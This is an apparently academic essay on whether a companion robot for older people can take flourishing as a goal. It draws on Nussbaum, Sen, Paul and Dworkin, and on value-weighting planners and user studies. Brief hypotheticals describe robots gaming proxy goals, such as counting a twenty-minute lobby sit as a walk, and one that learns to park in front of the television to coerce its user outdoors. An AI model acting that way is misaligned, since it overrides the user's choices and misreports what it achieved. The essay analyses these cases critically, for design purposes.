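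Nussbaum does not offer her list of ten capabilities as a complete account of a good life, and a person could be above the threshold on all ten and still live badly. In *Creating Capabilities*, she declines to give a comprehensive account of value, even for comparing the quality of life in different societies. Nussbaum (2014) describes capabilities as a space in which people can pursue flourishing, which they will understand in many different ways.

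The list isn't suitable for maximising either. Nussbaum wants everyone to reach a threshold for each capability, and says that a society that neglects one to promote the others has short-changed its citizens. In a score that added up all ten, gains in some capabilities could offset the neglect of another.

In *Human Rights and Capabilities*, Sen (2005) objects to a single complete list of capabilities that theorists fix for all purposes and all time. In *Capabilities, Lists, and Public Reason*, Sen (2004) had already compared making such a list to building a mausoleum. He does not object to lists as such. He helped develop the Human Development Index, which uses a very short one, and he thinks some basic capabilities will appear on every list.

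Sen gives three reasons against a fixed list of capabilities. First, people use lists for different purposes, and measuring poverty may call for different items from specifying human rights. Second, social conditions change. When India became independent in 1947, it was reasonable to concentrate on elementary education and basic health, but internet access has since become an important capability there. Third, public discussion can draw attention to overlooked capabilities, as feminist economists did with freedom from fixed family roles. A list of older people's needs written in 1990 would hardly have included getting online, but today an older person who can't may struggle to pay a bill.

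Sen also denies that anyone can fix the relative importance of the items. If food always came before shelter, the smallest improvement in a family's diet would outweigh a new roof. How much each item matters depends partly on how badly off people are in that respect. A designer who always ranked exercise above company would make the same mistake with a man who walks three miles a day but hasn't spoken to anyone in several days.

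Sen and Nussbaum disagree less than their dispute suggests. Sen finds Nussbaum's list extremely useful for stating minimal rights against deprivation, and Nussbaum leaves its detailed content to public deliberation. They mainly disagree about whether a philosopher can justify a list before the public has accepted it. Nussbaum thinks a philosopher can, because girls are entitled to an equal education even in a country that rejects the idea. Sen worries that a fixed list from pure theory gives the public no say in what goes on it. Nussbaum's case is stronger for items that protect people a majority would overlook, and Sen's is stronger for items that depend on time and place.

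Sen also argues that freedom depends on process as well as opportunity, a point that applies to any list of capabilities. In his example, Natasha decides to go out for the evening, and the authorities then order her to go out. She does what she had already chosen to do, but the order still violates her freedom. A robot would wrong a woman in a similar way if it switched off her television to make her take a walk she was about to take anyway. A goal that specified only the walk would not rule this out.

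### Ends that people work out as they go

A robot's user may revise her idea of a good life in an afternoon, whereas the societies that Nussbaum and Sen write about revise their lists of capabilities over years of argument.

Aristotle says that people deliberate about what contributes to their ends, not about the ends themselves. A doctor, for example, doesn't deliberate about whether to heal. Aurel Kolnai challenged this in *Deliberation Is of Ends* (1962), and David Wiggins later argued that "what contributes to" an end can include a more exact idea of the end itself. Someone who wants a good holiday has to decide what would count as one before she can look up trains. Henry Richardson calls this specification in *Practical Reasoning about Final Ends* (1994). A person specifies an end by adding details, such as where, when or with whom, so that achieving the detailed version is a way of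 achieving the original. She judges the detailed version by how well it fits with her other ends.

Suppose a grandmother wants to stay close to her family. At first she takes this to mean Sunday lunch, and her robot reminds everyone on Saturday. Then her daughter moves to Canada with the children. After some weeks of awkward video calls, the grandmother starts reading the youngest a bedtime story over the robot's screen, and realises that she had liked being useful at the lunches. She now has a different idea of what being close involves, as well as a new way to stay close.

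In some cases, people have probably always wanted what they later ask for, and a robot that studied them carefully enough would have known. A sceptic could say this of her wish to be useful. But she might instead have decided that closeness meant hearing all her grandchildren's news, and asked for longer calls. If both ideas fitted everything she had said and done before, there was no existing answer for the robot to discover, and she had to decide.

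This is mainly an argument against stating the aim in advance. A very general aim, such as closeness to one's family, could still be the same for everyone and last a lifetime. But software can't sensibly maximise closeness until someone has specified what it means, and a robot that still measured it by counting Sunday lunches after the move would be measuring the wrong thing. Many aims, such as finishing a course of antibiotics, are already clear enough to need no such work.

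In *Human Nature and Conduct* (1922), John Dewey described "ends-in-view", results that people foresee, use to guide what they are doing, and revise as they go. He observed that people set up targets to make their shooting more effective and meaningful, rather than shooting because targets exist. In *Theory of Valuation* (1939), he discussed Charles Lamb's comic story in which people discover roast pork when a house burns down with pigs inside, and then keep burning down houses to get more. Dewey thought nobody could judge the value of an end without considering what it takes to reach it.

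The father who agreed to walk before lunch might find after a month that his hip hurts and that he most enjoys talking to a neighbour along the way. Dewey would tell him to change the goal. But it is hard to tell learning from giving up, because if the father later stops seeing the neighbour and sits by the window, he can revise his goal to match that too. Dewey, who once called growth the only moral end, answered roughly that a good revision resolves the problem that prompted it and leaves the person able to learn and do more.

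Growth is itself a standard that applies to everyone throughout life, even though Dewey distrusted fixed ends. It is also hard to meet for people whose abilities are declining, and Sorell and Draper objected to Aristotle's standard for the same reason.

Alasdair MacIntyre kept a single aim for the whole of life but left its content open. In *After Virtue* (1981), he concluded provisionally that the good life is "the life spent in seeking for the good life for man". He had in mind a medieval quest, in which the knight learns what he is looking for by facing dangers on the way, unlike a miner, who already knows what gold is. Everyone has such a search to make, starting from a particular family, town and tradition. It lasts a lifetime, and nobody can say in advance what they will find. Trying to maximise the search would be odd, because someone who reconsidered their whole life every morning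 would have no time to live it.

Many people don't seem to be searching for anything, and are fine. MacIntyre can reply that people search by living, as when a retired man takes up gardening, finds it lonely and joins an allotment society. But if every life counts as a search, a designer can't use the idea to tell which lives are going well. The idea is more useful as a warning that a robot that fills every quiet hour with suggestions leaves its user little time to think about whether he wants any of them.

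### Experiences that change what a person values

L. A. Paul (2014), in *Transformative Experience*, describes choices that are hard to deliberate about because a person can't imagine what she is choosing. An experience is epistemically transformative if she can't know what it is like until she has it, and personally transformative if it changes what she cares about most. Having a first child can be both. A woman without children can't work out how much she would value being a parent, and if she becomes one, she may value it partly because it has changed her. Under the standard theory of rational choice, people should weight the value of each outcome by its probability and choose the option with the highest total. Paul argues that they can't do this for transformative choices because they don't know what values to assign to the outcomes.

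Old age brings several such changes, including widowhood, deafness and moving into a care home. A man may have sworn for years that he will never use a wheelchair. If he tries one, he may be miserable, or he may get to the river for the first time in three years and wish he had tried it sooner. A robot would stop mentioning wheelchairs if it served his present values, but would keep mentioning them if it served the values he might have later. Paul suggests that people facing such choices ask whether they want to discover who they would become. The man can answer that question, and a robot could help him do so by offering a week's trial of a wheelchair.

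He could also ask people who already use wheelchairs. Their reports are good evidence of how the change usually goes, so Paul's argument is weaker for experiences that many people have described. But those people judge by the values they have now. The man may enjoy the river only once he has stopped minding who sees him in the chair, and at present he doesn't want to stop minding.

Paul's argument therefore counts against an aim that stays the same for life or that the person could state in advance. It also makes maximising difficult, since a score based on the man's values would have to use either his earlier or his later ones. It doesn't show that different things are good for different people, because an objective-list theorist could say that getting to the river was good for the man all along and that only his wants changed.

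### Flourishing as a way of acting

The Gradient's *After Orthogonality*, an essay on AI alignment (the attempt to make AI systems act in line with human values), argues more radically that *eudaimonia* is a way of deliberating and acting. It concludes that treating *eudaimonia* as a state of the world for a machine to optimise is a mistake.

The essay begins with a puzzle about activities such as friendship. When two friends talk frankly late into the night, they are trying to become closer, yet the talk seems to be more than a means to friendship, because talks like this are a large part of what friendship is. The essay concludes that good actions in friendship, art or mathematics are examples of the activity at its best and also tend to produce more of it. It quotes the mathematician Terence Tao, who thinks the best mathematics belongs to a larger story and leads to further good mathematics.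 The standards of good work also develop as people try to meet them, so nobody can state them fully at the start.

Borrowing a term from MacIntyre, the essay calls such activities practices, and summarises how people pursue them as "promote x x-ingly". Someone who cares about honesty, for example, tries to promote it honestly. The essay gives a rough formula for this. Let x(a) be how honest an action a is, and let X be the total honesty of everything the robot does afterwards. The robot chooses the action with the highest value of

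f(x(a)) + g(expected X, given a)

where f and g both have upper limits, and the limit on g is lower. Suppose, for illustration, that f can't exceed 10 and g can't exceed 3. A truthful answer that scores 9 now and 1 for the future totals 10. A lie that scores 2 now can't total more than 5, however much honesty it would lead to later. A slightly less frank answer that scores 8 now and 3 for the future would win with 11, so the future still counts for something.

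The formula also makes the claim look less radical, because the robot is still maximising something, though it gives most weight to how it acts now. The essay acknowledges in a note that one can redescribe this kind of reasoning as maximising an unusual quantity. It suggests that a language model could provide the first honesty ratings and that human experts could judge whether later versions are better, so the robot would depend on those experts' idea of honesty.

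For companion robots, the most useful part of the essay is its account of "support practices". A good couples therapist, for example, helps a marriage without being part of it, and leaves the couple to run it. Similarly, a robot could help a man with poor eyesight play cards by reading out his hand and telling him whose turn it is, but let him choose which card to play, even if he chooses badly. A robot that maximised his wins would choose for him. A helper devoted to one couple or activity might harm everyone else, and the essay proposes general virtues such as kindness and honesty to prevent this.

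The Cosmos Institute's *The Model and the Tree* reaches a similar conclusion from John Stuart Mill's comparison of human nature to a tree that grows by its own inward forces. It argues that people have to direct their own lives to flourish, so no outside system can optimise flourishing for them. The computer scientist Stuart Russell proposes that machines should start out uncertain about human values and learn about them mainly from behaviour. The paper replies that behaviour reveals who people have been, not who they are trying to be, and that earlier recommendations may already have shaped it.

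This is a good reason not to let a robot infer a man's ideal life from ten years of his television habits, but the general conclusion is too strong. A robot can't flourish on a man's behalf, but it can measure and improve some of the conditions that help him flourish. For example, it can sensibly try to minimise the number of calls from his sister that he misses, as long as nobody mistakes that number for his flourishing.

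The table gives each position's answers to the four questions.

| Position | Same for everyone? | Same throughout life? | Statable in advance? | Suitable for maximising? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aristotle | yes | yes | in outline | no |
| Nussbaum, on the minimum only | yes | yes, unless people revise the list | in general terms | no, there is a threshold |
| Sen | a few basic items | depends on conditions | for a particular purpose | no, the weights vary |
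| Kolnai, Wiggins and Richardson | possibly, if very general | possibly, if very general | no | not until someone specifies it |
| Dewey | only growth | only growth | no | no |
| MacIntyre | only the search | only the search | no | no |
| Paul | leaves this open | no | not by the person concerned | not across the change |
| The Gradient's essay | the way of acting | the way of acting | no, standards develop | not as a state of the world |

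Hedonism offers the best case for maximising, since pleasure minus pain is at least the right kind of quantity to maximise, but this argument gives people who reject hedonism little reason to do so. Designers have more reason to adopt a general aim that they expect to hold for most people, as long as users can fill in the details and change them.

### When dementia changes what someone enjoys

Ruth ran a hardware shop for thirty years and hated anyone doing things for her. At 74, soon after doctors told her she had Alzheimer's disease, she wrote a letter asking her family and carers to let her do everything she could for herself, however long it took. She is now 81 and doesn't remember the letter. She can still button her cardigan if a robot talks her through it, but it takes twenty minutes and often makes her cry. If the robot calls a carer to dress her, she holds out her arms and hums.

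Ronald Dworkin defended people's earlier wishes in *Life's Dominion* (1993). He distinguished experiential interests, which concern how life feels, from critical interests, which concern whether a person is living the kind of life she thinks good. Ruth's pleasure in having someone dress her is an experiential interest. Her independence was a critical interest, and Dworkin thought such interests survive even when a person has forgotten them, because they concern her life as a whole. He also thought the point of autonomy was to let people shape their lives according to their own character and convictions. Ruth can't do that now, but she could when she wrote the letter, so on his view respecting her autonomy means respecting what she decided then.

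Dworkin's own example was harder. It concerned Margo, a real woman with Alzheimer's who seemed very happy in a medical student's account. Dworkin imagined that, while still competent, she had signed a document refusing treatment for any other life-threatening illness. He concluded that treating her would violate her autonomy, though he allowed that there might still be good reasons to do it.

Rebecca Dresser replied in a 1995 article, *Dworkin on Dementia*. She doubted that everyone cares as much as Dworkin assumed about the shape of their life as a whole, since many people live a day at a time. People who write such documents may know little about what dementia will be like for them, the kind of ignorance Paul later described, and they can't reconsider once they are ill. Dresser also drew on Derek Parfit's work on personal identity to suggest that a person with severe dementia may be too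 weakly connected psychologically to her earlier self for that self to have much authority over her. She wanted carers to protect the interests the person has now.

On Dworkin's view, the robot would aim to keep Ruth dressing herself, so it would talk her through the buttons. On Dresser's view, it would aim to keep her comfortable and content, so it would call the carer. The goal on Dworkin's view comes from Ruth's own convictions, so it may differ from the goal for her neighbour but stays the same as her illness advances. The goal on Dresser's view changes as Ruth does, and probably becomes more like everyone else's, because people with advanced dementia have fewer projects of their own and mostly need comfort, company and relief from pain.

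Neither view is easy to turn into instructions. Ruth didn't say in her letter what should happen if dressing herself made her cry, so somebody has to work out the details of her wish without her help. She may have been thinking of a bossy nurse, not a carer she likes. A robot that considered only Ruth's mood this morning would have the carer do everything, and she might lose abilities she would have enjoyed using next month. Dresser's view needn't lead to this, since Ruth's present interests include how she will feel next month.

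Agnieszka Jaworska argued in 1999 that many people with Alzheimer's can still value things after they have lost the ability to plan their lives. If Ruth sometimes pushes the carer's hand away from her top button and looks pleased when she has done it up, she probably still cares about doing something for herself. The robot could remind the carer to leave that button to her.

Dresser has the better case for everyday goals like getting dressed, because following Ruth's letter would mean upsetting her every morning for the sake of a conviction she can't remember. Dworkin's view is more persuasive about rare decisions that affect how a whole life ends. But Ruth's earlier wishes should still count in everyday matters when following them does her little harm now. If she never let anyone photograph her, for example, the robot shouldn't send pictures of her in her nightdress to her family, even if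 she smiles at the camera.

### A fixed minimum

One compromise is to fix a minimum for everyone and leave the rest of a good life open. In Ethos' *Interview with Martha C Nussbaum* (2007), she describes her project as a "minimum threshold conception of justice". A care home might require every robot to call for help when a resident is badly hurt and to give each resident a real chance to talk to another person every day. Beyond that, Frank could spend his time alone and another resident could sing in her choir.

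A minimum can be the same for everyone without implying that everyone should live alike. People can state much of it in advance, because they agree more readily about what is intolerable than about what is best. It also doesn't have to change whenever a resident does. Ruth needed shelter and relief from pain at 60, and she still needs them at 81. Once a resident has enough, the robot doesn't need to push for more, which removes one of the main dangers of maximising.

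But parts of the minimum can still conflict. Nussbaum's list includes both good health and moving freely from place to place, and a man who walks unsteadily may have to risk one for the other. She accepts that societies may need to set temporary priorities, but the robot still has to respond when he stands up. People can also disagree about how high to set the minimum. One phone call a week might be plenty for a man with friends down the corridor but far too little for a woman who has none. If the minimum has to reflect every such difference, it gradually becomes a full account of a good life.

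Someone also has to choose the target. Claassen (2011), in *Making Capability Lists*, contrasts Nussbaum's approach, in which philosophical theory sets the list of capabilities, with Sen's, in which people choose the list through democratic deliberation. Sen's approach isn't neutral either. Jansson (2015), in *Sen's Perfectionist 'Reason To Value'*, argues that it assumes deliberation is valuable without first submitting that assumption to deliberation. A woman who would rather follow her church's teaching than debate it might not agree that debate should settle what matters.

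In practice, manufacturers often set the minimum standard for a good life by default when they decide which functions a user can't turn off. They are badly placed to set it because they benefit from a minimum that their product already meets. An elected government has a better claim to set one for everyone, provided that older people and their carers can take part in the decision and reopen it later.

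The compromise works least well for Ruth. Nussbaum allows for disagreement about the good life by proposing that people be given opportunities they are free to turn down, but Ruth can't turn down an opportunity she doesn't understand. Whoever sets up her robot has to decide how much company, exercise and quiet she will actually get, which requires some view of what is good for her.

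## From a stated purpose to a robot's behaviour

Joan, a hypothetical 79-year-old, lives alone with a wheeled robot that can talk, fetch things and learn new skills. When she and her niece set it up, they told it to "help her stay well". They both know roughly what they mean by this purpose, but somebody has to work out from it what the robot should do, such as whether to mention a walk or keep quiet on a wet Tuesday afternoon.

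Baldassarre and colleagues describe the steps from a stated purpose to behaviour in robots that keep learning after they leave the factory. Such a robot practises on its own, guided by software that rewards novelty, surprise or improvement in its skills. This makes it adaptable, but it may also do things nobody wants, such as searching a personal bag or breaking fragile objects. The researchers want people's purposes to direct the learning, which raises four problems. The robot has to form an internal version of the purpose that matches the human one, connect that version to goals in a particular home, acquire the skill to reach them, and choose between purposes when they conflict.

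### Getting the purpose into the robot

Baldassarre and colleagues start from a space P, whose points describe possible situations in terms that matter to a person. For Joan, one dimension might be how much she moves about in a day and another how often she sees friends. A utility function u gives each point a number for how much she wants it. With the subscripts left out, her purpose is the set of points that have some utility:

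Pᵁ = {p in P : u(p) ≠ 0}

Situations she wants to avoid, such as a fall, can have negative utility.

If a designer hardwires one of the robot's desires (its internal versions of what people want), it is a "need", such as keeping the battery charged or not hurting anyone. If the robot learns a desire from a user, it is a "mission". Let M be the space in which the robot represents situations, and let a be a function that matches each point in M to a point in P. The mission is then

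Mᵁ = {m in M : a(m) in Pᵁ}, with u(m) = u(a(m))

A correct mission contains whatever matches the person's purpose and adopts the person's utilities, but this definition doesn't provide a way to get one. For instance, if the robot represents movement by how far Joan gets from her armchair, a bus ride will earn as many points as a long walk.

Hardwiring works well for safety rules that every customer needs, but the designer has never met Joan and doesn't know what she wants. The robot could instead infer the mission from examples of what she wants, or she could state it in ordinary language. If she states it, the purpose and the mission can be the same sentence, though Baldassarre and colleagues admit that the user and the robot may still interpret it differently.

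The user can also leave something out of the mission. In the paper's example, a robot with the mission of visiting people during the day also visits them at night, when they are asleep, because nothing in the mission discourages this. The user then has to add a second instruction, with a penalty of 10 for each night visit.

*From Language to Drives* (Cerdas-Vargas, Romero and Duro, 2026) tests a system that uses language models to turn a spoken purpose into missions for a robot. One model questions the user until she confirms that it has understood her. A second turns the agreed purpose into weighted missions, and a third writes a "drive" for each mission, a formula that equals zero when the mission is complete and grows as the robot gets further from completing it. If the mission is to put a red apple on the right of a table, the drive is max(0, 0.5 − x), where x is the apple's position.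 A similar drive for Joan might be max(0, 20 − minutes walked).

The researchers wrote 45 vague requests for three table-top tasks, such as sorting cylinders. They compared the system's final description of each task with an ideal one, using a similarity score where 1 means the same meaning. The vague requests scored between 0.4 and 0.6. After a dialogue with the user, the scores were consistently high and significantly higher than without the dialogue. The dialogue took 4.5 rounds on average, or 3 when the system also had a picture of the intended result.

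Even after dialogue, the third model failed to write valid drives for the hardest task, stacking cylinders by size, in 6 of 15 cases, usually because the questions hadn't removed an ambiguity. When the researchers ran an ambiguous purpose through the system several times, they often got different drives. They suggest treating such differences as a sign that the robot should ask more questions, which would be useful in Joan's home too.

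But these tasks were much easier than Joan's, because the researchers could write an ideal description of stacked cylinders, while Joan may be working out what she means by "well" as she answers. In the apple task, later steps got higher weights to keep the steps in order, not because one apple mattered more than another. Joan's niece could easily mistake weights like these for her aunt's priorities.

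van Lier, Marinucci and colleagues (2026), in *Acceptable Misalignment*, argue that nobody can fully align a robot with human values. Whoever chooses the values may not represent everyone affected. A short list of values leaves a lot to interpretation, while a long one may contain conflicts. Values also change, and engineers may be unable to encode all the exceptions. The paper, two of whose authors also worked on the purpose framework, recommends asking which remaining failures are acceptable. The designer of a playground can't stop children from falling, but she can make sure that they don't fall far or land on anything hard.

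### From the purpose to a walk

"Staying well" has to become different goals in different places. Let O be the robot's possible observations in one setting, and let g match each observation to a point in the robot's mission space. The robot's goal in that setting is

G = {o in O : g(o) in Mᵁ}

In Joan's flat, the goal might be to see her leave in her outdoor shoes and come back twenty minutes later. At her niece's house in the country, it might be to see her reach the orchard gate. *Focusing Robot Open-Ended Reinforcement Learning Through Users' Purposes* describes one way to connect a purpose to goals like these. The robot takes a spoken purpose, identifies the objects around it, and uses a language model to work out which are relevant. For Joan's walk, these might be her shoes, her coat and her stick.

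Joan and the robot perceive the world differently, so Baldassarre and colleagues want her goal and the robot's goal to correspond to the same states of the world. The two goals may not match, because the robot relies on a proxy and any proxy can mislead. Joan could put on her outdoor shoes, sit in the lobby for twenty minutes and come back, and the robot would have observed everything it was looking for.

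The robot then has to acquire the skill to reach its goals. Let R(s) be its competence at bringing about a state s, on a scale from 0 to 1, and let θ be the lowest competence the user will accept. Baldassarre and colleagues distinguish two standards:

- For at least one state s that fulfils the purpose, R(s) > θ.
- For every state s that fulfils the purpose, R(s) > θ.

Joan needs only one kind of walk, so the first standard is enough for her. A care home that wants its robot to help with whatever exercise each resident chooses needs a standard closer to the second.

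Most of the framework's examples involve objects such as fruit, and a robot that gets better at sorting fruit is a better robot. But Joan does the walking herself, so the robot's skill is partly skill at influencing her. If it learns by trial and error, it may find that she goes out most reliably when it parks in front of the television. It would then be better at getting her to walk, but she would be furious. The robot needs another purpose that rules this out, and a way to choose between the two purposes.

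### A planner that weighs values

Baldassarre and colleagues suggest two ways for a robot to choose between purposes. With a strict ranking, the robot satisfies the most important purpose up to a threshold before it turns to the next one. In a more flexible method, priorities change with the circumstances, and the robot picks a purpose at random, favouring those with higher priority.

A planner for an imagined care system shows in more detail how priorities can change. Cranefield, Winikoff and colleagues (2017), in *No Pizza for You*, have it choose dinner for an older user. The planner takes account of four values: what she wants, her health, her wealth and sustainability. Each step in a plan, such as walking to the pizzeria, has numbers for its effects on these values. Each value also has a target T and a current level S, which falls over time if nothing promotes it. The planner picks the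 meal that minimises

the sum, over all the values, of salience × max(T − S, 0)²

Here S is the level after the meal, and salience is how much the value matters in the situation. Because the shortfall is squared, a value twice as far below its target counts four times as much.

In the paper's first case, the four values have equal salience and a target of 100 each. Desire starts at 110, health at 50, wealth at 80 and sustainability at 20. The table gives the paper's figures for each meal's effects and the total its printed formula produces. The meal with the lowest total should be chosen.

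| Meal | Desire | Health | Wealth | Sustainability | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen meal | +10 | +10 | −7 | +15 | 6,554 |
| Toast | +5 | −10 | −1 | +20 | 7,641 |
| Pizza from a local firm | +20 | −3 | −20 | +8.5 | 9,521 |
| Pizza from a multinational | +20 | −5 | −10 | −5 | 11,150 |

The frozen meal wins easily, but Cranefield and colleagues report that their program chose the local pizza. The printed formula or figures must therefore differ from what the program used. The researchers ran the example on a computer, without a robot or a user. A family would struggle to notice such an error at home, because both meals look like reasonable choices.

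Under this formula, how much the user wants pizza also makes no difference to the total, because desire starts above its target. If she has often had her way recently, what she wants tonight doesn't count. Deciding what to eat yesterday doesn't take away Joan's right to decide today, though the formula might be a sensible way to ration treats. Dignum, Dignum and colleagues (2018), in *Design for Values for Social Robot Architectures*, say that a customer should be free to decide whether to order a pizza, though not how much to pay for it. A planner that treats Joan's decision as just another quantity to raise to a target doesn't give her that freedom.

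### The skipped walk

Joan usually goes out at three, and today she hasn't moved. The robot can say nothing, remind her once, or keep prompting her until she goes. Suppose its designer scores each option from 0 to 1 for health and for autonomy. (These scores are invented, like Joan.) The designer then gives health a weight w between 0 and 1, and the robot chooses the option with the highest value of

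U = w × health + (1 − w) × autonomy

| Option | Health | Autonomy | U | U if w = 0.2 | U if w = 0.5 | U if w = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Say nothing | 0 | 1 | 1 − w | **0.80** | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Remind once | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.8 − 0.3w | 0.74 | **0.65** | 0.56 |
| Keep prompting | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.2 + 0.5w | 0.30 | 0.45 | **0.60** |

Silence and one reminder tie when 1 − w = 0.8 − 0.3w, which gives w = 2/7, or about 0.29. One reminder and repeated prompting tie when 0.8 − 0.3w = 0.2 + 0.5w, which gives w = 3/4. So silence scores highest when w is below 2/7, one reminder when w is between 2/7 and 3/4, and repeated prompting when w is above 3/4.

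The arithmetic is simple, but it doesn't determine what w should be. A designer who sets w at 0.8 has decided that Joan's exercise matters four times as much as her freedom to run her own afternoon. That is a judgement about what makes her life go well, and Joan may never know that anyone made it.

The scores also depend on judgement. Someone who thinks autonomy only means having the final decision might give repeated prompting 0.9 for autonomy instead of 0.2, since Joan can still refuse. The robot would then keep prompting her at any weight above 1/8. Two designers who agree on how much autonomy matters could therefore build very different robots if they define it differently.

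Even correcting a factual prediction can stop the robot from ever choosing the most moderate option. Suppose Joan usually ignores the first reminder, so the health score for one reminder should be 0.1 instead of 0.5. With the corrected score, the robot doesn't choose one reminder at any value of w. As w rises past 8/15, it switches directly from silence to repeated prompting.

With a fixed w, the robot also treats every afternoon alike. In Cranefield's planner, a value becomes more pressing when it falls below its target, so a robot built that way would push harder after a week of missed walks. That is sensible if Joan has got out of the habit, but if she has a sore foot, the robot would push hardest when she most needs it to stop.

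### Weighted sums, priority rankings and hard limits

Suppose the designer adds a rule that the robot may choose only options with an autonomy score of at least 0.5. Repeated prompting scores 0.2, so the rule excludes it at every weight. Even at w = 1, when only health counts, the robot reminds Joan once and then stops.

A large penalty in a weighted sum doesn't give the same guarantee. The robot that visited people at night had a penalty of 10 for doing so, but 11 points from other purposes would outweigh it. In a weighted sum, enough of one good can make up for any loss of another. This is the method's main weakness, but also its main strength, because most daily decisions involve giving up a little of one thing for more of another.

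A strict priority ranking allows no such exchange. If autonomy always comes first, the robot says nothing, because silence has the highest autonomy score. If health always comes first, it keeps prompting. Many people would probably choose to remind Joan just once, but the robot never does this under either ranking, because one reminder isn't the best option for either value. Sen's objection to always putting food before shelter also applies here.

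Baldassarre's version of a ranking avoids this by using thresholds. If the robot first secures an autonomy score of 0.5 and then does as much as it can for health, it reminds her once. It does the same if the two values are swapped. In this example, the thresholds matter more than the order of the values. Sorell and Draper's ranking isn't strict either, because it makes an exception for major harm.

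Hard limits also have problems. If the designer adds a minimum health score of 0.6, no option meets both limits, and the robot needs another rule for that case. Limits also depend on accurate scores. The designer who gave repeated prompting 0.9 for autonomy could keep the limit of 0.5, and the robot could still keep prompting Joan all afternoon.

Van Lier and colleagues point out that a low probability doesn't make a catastrophic or irreversible harm acceptable, while people may tolerate a fairly frequent failure that is contained and easy to fix. This suggests using hard limits for the gravest harms, such as injuring Joan or locking her in, and weights for small matters, such as when to mention the walk. Some risk will remain, since a robot that stops after one reminder may let her lose strength over a winter. Van Lier and colleagues would accept such a risk only if the robot's designers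 had credibly limited it, could justify it publicly, and remained willing to revise their assessment of it.

Sometimes a designer can avoid the conflict. Dignum and colleagues suggest arranging the robot's surroundings so that it never has to make a moral decision it can't handle. A robot that can't control the television, for example, doesn't need a rule against switching it off to get Joan outdoors.

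### Who supplies the numbers?

For *Users' Perspectives on Value Awareness in Social Robots*, Abbo and Belpaeme (2023) asked 17 volunteers in small groups to design home robots that take account of people's values. Most of the 12 designs had rules that the robot couldn't break, such as not harming people. In nine, an owner or administrator had authority when people gave conflicting orders. Two groups wanted the robot to freeze in a conflict, but in Joan's case freezing would be the same as saying nothing, which has a health score of 0.

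One participant had the better idea of having the robot ask people for their reasons. In his example, one person tells the robot to clear the table and another tells it not to. The robot asks why and learns that the second person wants another glass of water. Joan's robot could likewise ask why she hasn't gone out, which wasn't among the three options. If she says that her foot hurts, the robot can offer to ring the doctor and no longer needs to consider the weight or the scores.

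Abbo and Belpaeme conclude that people are largely unaware that a robot's behaviour might not match their values, and so aren't worried about it. But their participants were between 15 and 29 years old, and mostly imagined robots doing their housework. An older person who expects a robot to comment on her habits might worry much more.

Zhong and Schmiedel (2025), in *Which Values Matter to Socially Assistive Robots in Elder Care Settings?*, studied a case much closer to Joan's. They interviewed 23 people connected with a nursing home, including residents, carers, therapists and relatives, about a robot that would remind residents of therapy sessions and take them there. Participants picked the three most important of 14 values for each of the robot's tasks, so a person could put privacy first when the robot was looking for a resident and safety first when it was guiding her down a corridor.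 A single w for the whole day would lose that distinction. The researchers also draw attention to calmness, which earlier work had neglected. Joan's designer left it out too, and repeated prompting would probably score badly on it.

People with different jobs may give different weights to a robot's goals. Zhong and Schmiedel describe an earlier study of robots that could use a camera to detect falls in the bathroom. Caregivers thought watching was a necessary part of their duties, while medical staff wanted the robot to stop filming as soon as the older person asked. The researchers in that study responded by designing software that analyses how people's joints move and doesn't store the camera images. A better design like this can do more for everyone than a compromise between two sets of weights.

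*A Value-Driven Eldercare Robot* (2018) instead proposes that a consensus of ethicists determine the principles for a robot's behaviour. It argues that people are more likely to agree about how machines should treat us than about how we should treat one another. In *Ensuring Ethical Behavior from Autonomous Systems*, Anderson and Anderson describe a robot whose duties include minimising harm, respecting autonomy and keeping commitments. The robot compares its possible actions in pairs, using a learned principle for deciding which is ethically preferable, and chooses the most preferable action. Designers then don't have to choose weights by hand, but the principle still contains somebody's judgement about when a person's health matters more than her wish to be left alone.

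Ethicists may well agree that a robot shouldn't nag people all day, but they are less likely to know whether a particular person finds a reminder helpful or insulting. Ramanayake and Nallur (2024) note that ethical requirements can differ even between areas of the same region, so they let people tune their simulated elder-care robot to suit the place where it works. These requirements can differ just as much between two people in the same block of flats.

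Software could also try to infer Joan's weights from what she does, but asking her is simpler. She can't be expected to know whether her w is 0.4 or 0.6, but she can easily say that one reminder is fine and three are too many. On the original scores, that answer is consistent with every weight between 2/7 and 3/4.

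## Measuring flourishing, and what studies of robots have found

Joan can say how many reminders she wants, but finding out whether a year with the robot has improved her life requires measuring how she is doing and estimating how she would have done without it. Flourishing has several parts and develops over years, but most studies of robots last days or weeks and record things like smiles, agitation or answers to a questionnaire.

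### Three psychological needs

Some proposals for judging a robot's effects start from self-determination theory, which the psychologists Edward Deci and Richard Ryan set out in the 1980s. The theory holds that everyone has three basic psychological needs. Autonomy here means acting willingly and by choice, so someone who depends on a carer can still have it. Competence means feeling effective at what one does. Relatedness means feeling connected to other people, and includes both giving and receiving care.

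In *A Psychological Need-Fulfillment Perspective for Designing Social Robots that Support Well-Being*, Janssen and Schadenberg (2024) argue that roboticists should check these needs at several levels, or "spheres", of a user's experience. They adapt an existing model of technology use, keeping four of its six spheres. The table applies these four to Joan's autonomy.

| Sphere | What it covers | A question to ask about Joan |
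|---|---|---|
| Interface | how the robot communicates | Can she choose its voice, or have it use a screen instead? |
| Task | what she and the robot do together | Can she choose which exercises to do, and when? |
| Behaviour | the wider activity that the task serves | Does she want to be active for reasons of her own? |
| Life | how her life goes as a whole | Does she direct her own days more than she did before? |

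A robot can satisfy a need in one sphere and frustrate it in another. Joan might like its voice but resent its strict exercise rules. It can also support one need at the expense of another. Janssen and Schadenberg give the example of a classroom robot that talks louder and waves its arms when pupils stop paying attention, which may help them learn but make them feel controlled. So far, researchers have mostly studied the interface and task spheres, and know much less about the behaviour and life spheres.

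The theory also distinguishes between reasons for doing the same thing. Joan might walk because the robot won't stop asking, because she would feel guilty if she didn't, because she thinks it protects her hip, or because walking has always been part of who she is. A step counter would record the same walk in all four cases. According to the theory, the walk does more for her well-being when the reason is more fully her own.

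Janssen and Schadenberg say that people need all three things whether or not they want them. This makes the theory resemble an objective list with three items, although its defenders rely more on data than on philosophical argument. They cite decades of studies in which people whose needs were met had higher well-being. Those studies are a good reason to offer company to Frank, who didn't want to join the fishing forum, but they don't show that he is worse off alone, because a pattern across many people can have exceptions.

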